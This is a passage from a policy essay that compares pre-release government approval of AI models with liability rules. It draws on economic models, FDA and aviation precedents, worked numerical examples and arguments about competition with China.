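Daniel Castro makes the most direct case against approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. Castro, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, points out that companies often develop models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He expects the uncertainty and cost of approval to discourage experiments. In 2023 Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many official assessments would be out of date before they were finished.

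A five-year review would destroy all the value of a model that is useful for only one year. But most AI proposals involve much shorter delays, such as the 45-day waiting period in the Senate's AI Safety Board bill. In the worked example, if 1 percent of models are harmful and can't be withdrawn quickly, the 80 percent test could take almost eight months and still be better than immediate release. If only 0.1 percent are harmful, even a one-month test is worse than immediate release. Castro's objection is therefore strongest for people who think very few models are dangerous.

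Aviation also shows the danger of hurrying. Henry and colleagues note that tests of the Boeing 737 MAX took less than two years. A fixed deadline can also cause problems if officials approve a product because time has run out. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times, although the agency disputed some of their data.

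Castro adds that advanced AI is not the main cause of weak cybersecurity. Hospitals and power companies already run insecure software, and he would rather repair it than hold back AI. This is sensible, but repairs take time. A review that gave defenders a model some weeks before everyone else would help them make the repairs, and Sexton proposes this kind of early access.

### Protection for incumbents

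Thierer and Chilson expect companies that help write the first rules to raise costs for their rivals, and think open-source developers would suffer most. The evidence from medicine supports them. Small firms were rarely first in Stern's study, and in Rogers's they gained most when the rules were relaxed. Even the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which takes a much more favourable view of the FDA, calls the agency a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition.

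The cost of approval matters less for a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. The rules would do more damage if they also covered small developers who modify someone else's model.

More competition doesn't always improve safety. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models companies racing for a market that only one can win. Each company spends less on investigating harm than a monopolist would, because the research takes resources away from the race. Together, they can still spend more than the monopolist. This is more likely when luck largely decides the winner, because a company that pauses to study harm then gives up less of its chance of winning.

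### Losing ground to China

Castro warns that other countries will keep building frontier models and that anyone can download the open-weight ones. American companies would bear the cost of approval while criminals used a foreign model. Castro, Thierer and Chilson don't name China, but most American politicians who make this argument have it in mind, as President Trump did when he called off the first version of his executive order.

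A one-month review before release doesn't have to slow development by a month, because a company can train its next model while officials examine the last one. If every release is reviewed this way, a six-month lead in released products becomes a five-month lead, but it doesn't shrink by another month with each new model. The lead would shrink further if the loss of revenue or user feedback slowed the company's research, which is plausible but hasn't been measured. Requiring approval for training runs, by contrast, delays the research itself.

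Foreign companies selling models in the United States would normally have to pass the same review as American ones, so the rule wouldn't necessarily give them an advantage there. Chinese developers also have to wait for officials to clear their chatbots, so American companies wouldn't be the only ones to face delays.

Open-weight models from abroad are the harder problem. Suppose a foreign model soon does the same damage in half the cases where the one-month test stops a harmful model. In the 1 percent case, the value of testing falls from 8.35 to 4.35, which is still more than the 1.88 from immediate release. Testing is worse than immediate release only if it prevents less than about a fifth of the damage it was meant to stop. Foreign competition therefore weakens the case for approval, but defeats it only if equally dangerous models appear abroad almost at once.

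### Liability in place of approval

Castro would instead treat AI more like speech, which American law mostly punishes after the fact, through rules on fraud or defamation. Thierer and Chilson also prefer to rely on existing agencies and courts. But they list "expanded liability for AI developers" among the proposals they oppose, so critics of approval disagree on how much liability should replace it.

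Under liability, courts judge harm that has already happened, and safe products don't have to wait for approval. A company that expects to pay for damage also has a reason to look for possible harm in advance. Rogers found that adverse events fell most where liability was higher, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits can replace some official review.

Liability deters companies least when the potential harm is largest. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected loss to society is $5 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $200 million. It would refuse to pay $1 billion for a safeguard that removed the whole risk, even though the safeguard would save society an expected $5 billion. A company with a much higher valuation might not do better, because the catastrophe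 could immediately wipe out most of that value.

Victims would also have to prove what caused the harm. AI Now calls this a significant barrier, because a finished product may combine a model, data and software from several companies. If a criminal used the model, a court would also have to decide how much to blame its developer. Henry and colleagues cite work by Steven Shavell and others showing that combining liability with advance regulation works better than either alone when companies can escape lawsuits or courts are unpredictable. Both conditions seem likely for AI.

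Even a company that can pay damages may respond to liability in the wrong way. In the model by Henry and colleagues, if a good product also benefits other people, the level of liability that makes a company withdraw a product at the right time also makes it test too little and release too early. Liability reduces the profit from a successful product, so the company has less reason to find out whether the product is good.

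Liability can also discourage innovation. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law. Some earlier studies found no such effect, so the effect probably varies between industries. But critics who reject approval because it slows innovation can't assume that liability wouldn't slow it too.

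### Irreversible harm and the incentive to test

Sexton argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and that a model which might help someone build a biological weapon deserves at least as much care. Some of the harm could be irreversible. In the worked example, testing is worth far more than immediate release when the harm is irreversible (first column), but only slightly more when it can be reversed (third column). Irreversibility matters in the economic models too, since Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting depends on sectors that can't switch back.

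This argument shows only that a perfect test would be valuable, not that an agency could run a good one. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about applying drug regulation to AI remain. But irreversibility lowers the standard a test has to meet, as the one-in-six figure suggests.

Sexton also rejects the complaint that approval would put politicians in charge of releases. He argues that they already are, as the order against Fable showed, and that a law would at least make them follow the evidence. He criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. A clear decision would also have some commercial value, because customers could plan to use a model that officials had cleared and were unlikely to withdraw a week later.

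AI Now's best argument is that a company will do the most to satisfy a regulator when it can't sell its product until the regulator approves it. After release, the regulator has to find a problem, prove it and impose a penalty, and large technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary expense. The FDA's record fits this argument, since its power drops considerably once a drug is on sale. To win approval, companies also had to find out how their drugs worked, which produced knowledge they otherwise had little reason to collect.

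Figueroa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the weakness of regulation after release. In their model, the regulator can't investigate a product until it is on the market, and can then fine the company, ban the product or investigate further. They find that rules that make the regulator act efficiently give the company no reason to study harm in advance. If the expected harm is modest, the product stays on sale while the danger is unknown, so any discovery can only bring a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless the company reveals what it knows, and if it does, the fine takes all the profit.

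The result depends on the product being hard to change, as asbestos is. An AI developer that finds a fault can often fix it and go on selling, so it has more reason to look for faults. Figueroa and colleagues also think that whoever can investigate more cheaply should do so. For frontier models that is usually the developer, which knows the system best, although it also needs the same staff and computing power for its next model.

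AI Now doesn't recommend a new agency, and it thinks FDA-style approval suits finished applications better than the general models behind them. It also wants regulators to demand proof of benefits, since nobody can weigh risks against benefits that companies have only asserted. The worked example has the same problem, because its result depends as much on the benefit of a safe model (1 unit a month) as on the loss from a harmful one (1,000 units), and regulators have hardly begun to measure either.

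Sexton's proposal to make refusals temporary would reduce the loss from the second error. Suppose that in the 1 percent case the agency re-examined every model it had rejected and, after three more months, released only the safe ones. Each of those models would still have eight months of use left, and the value of the one-month test would rise from 8.35 to about 8.74.
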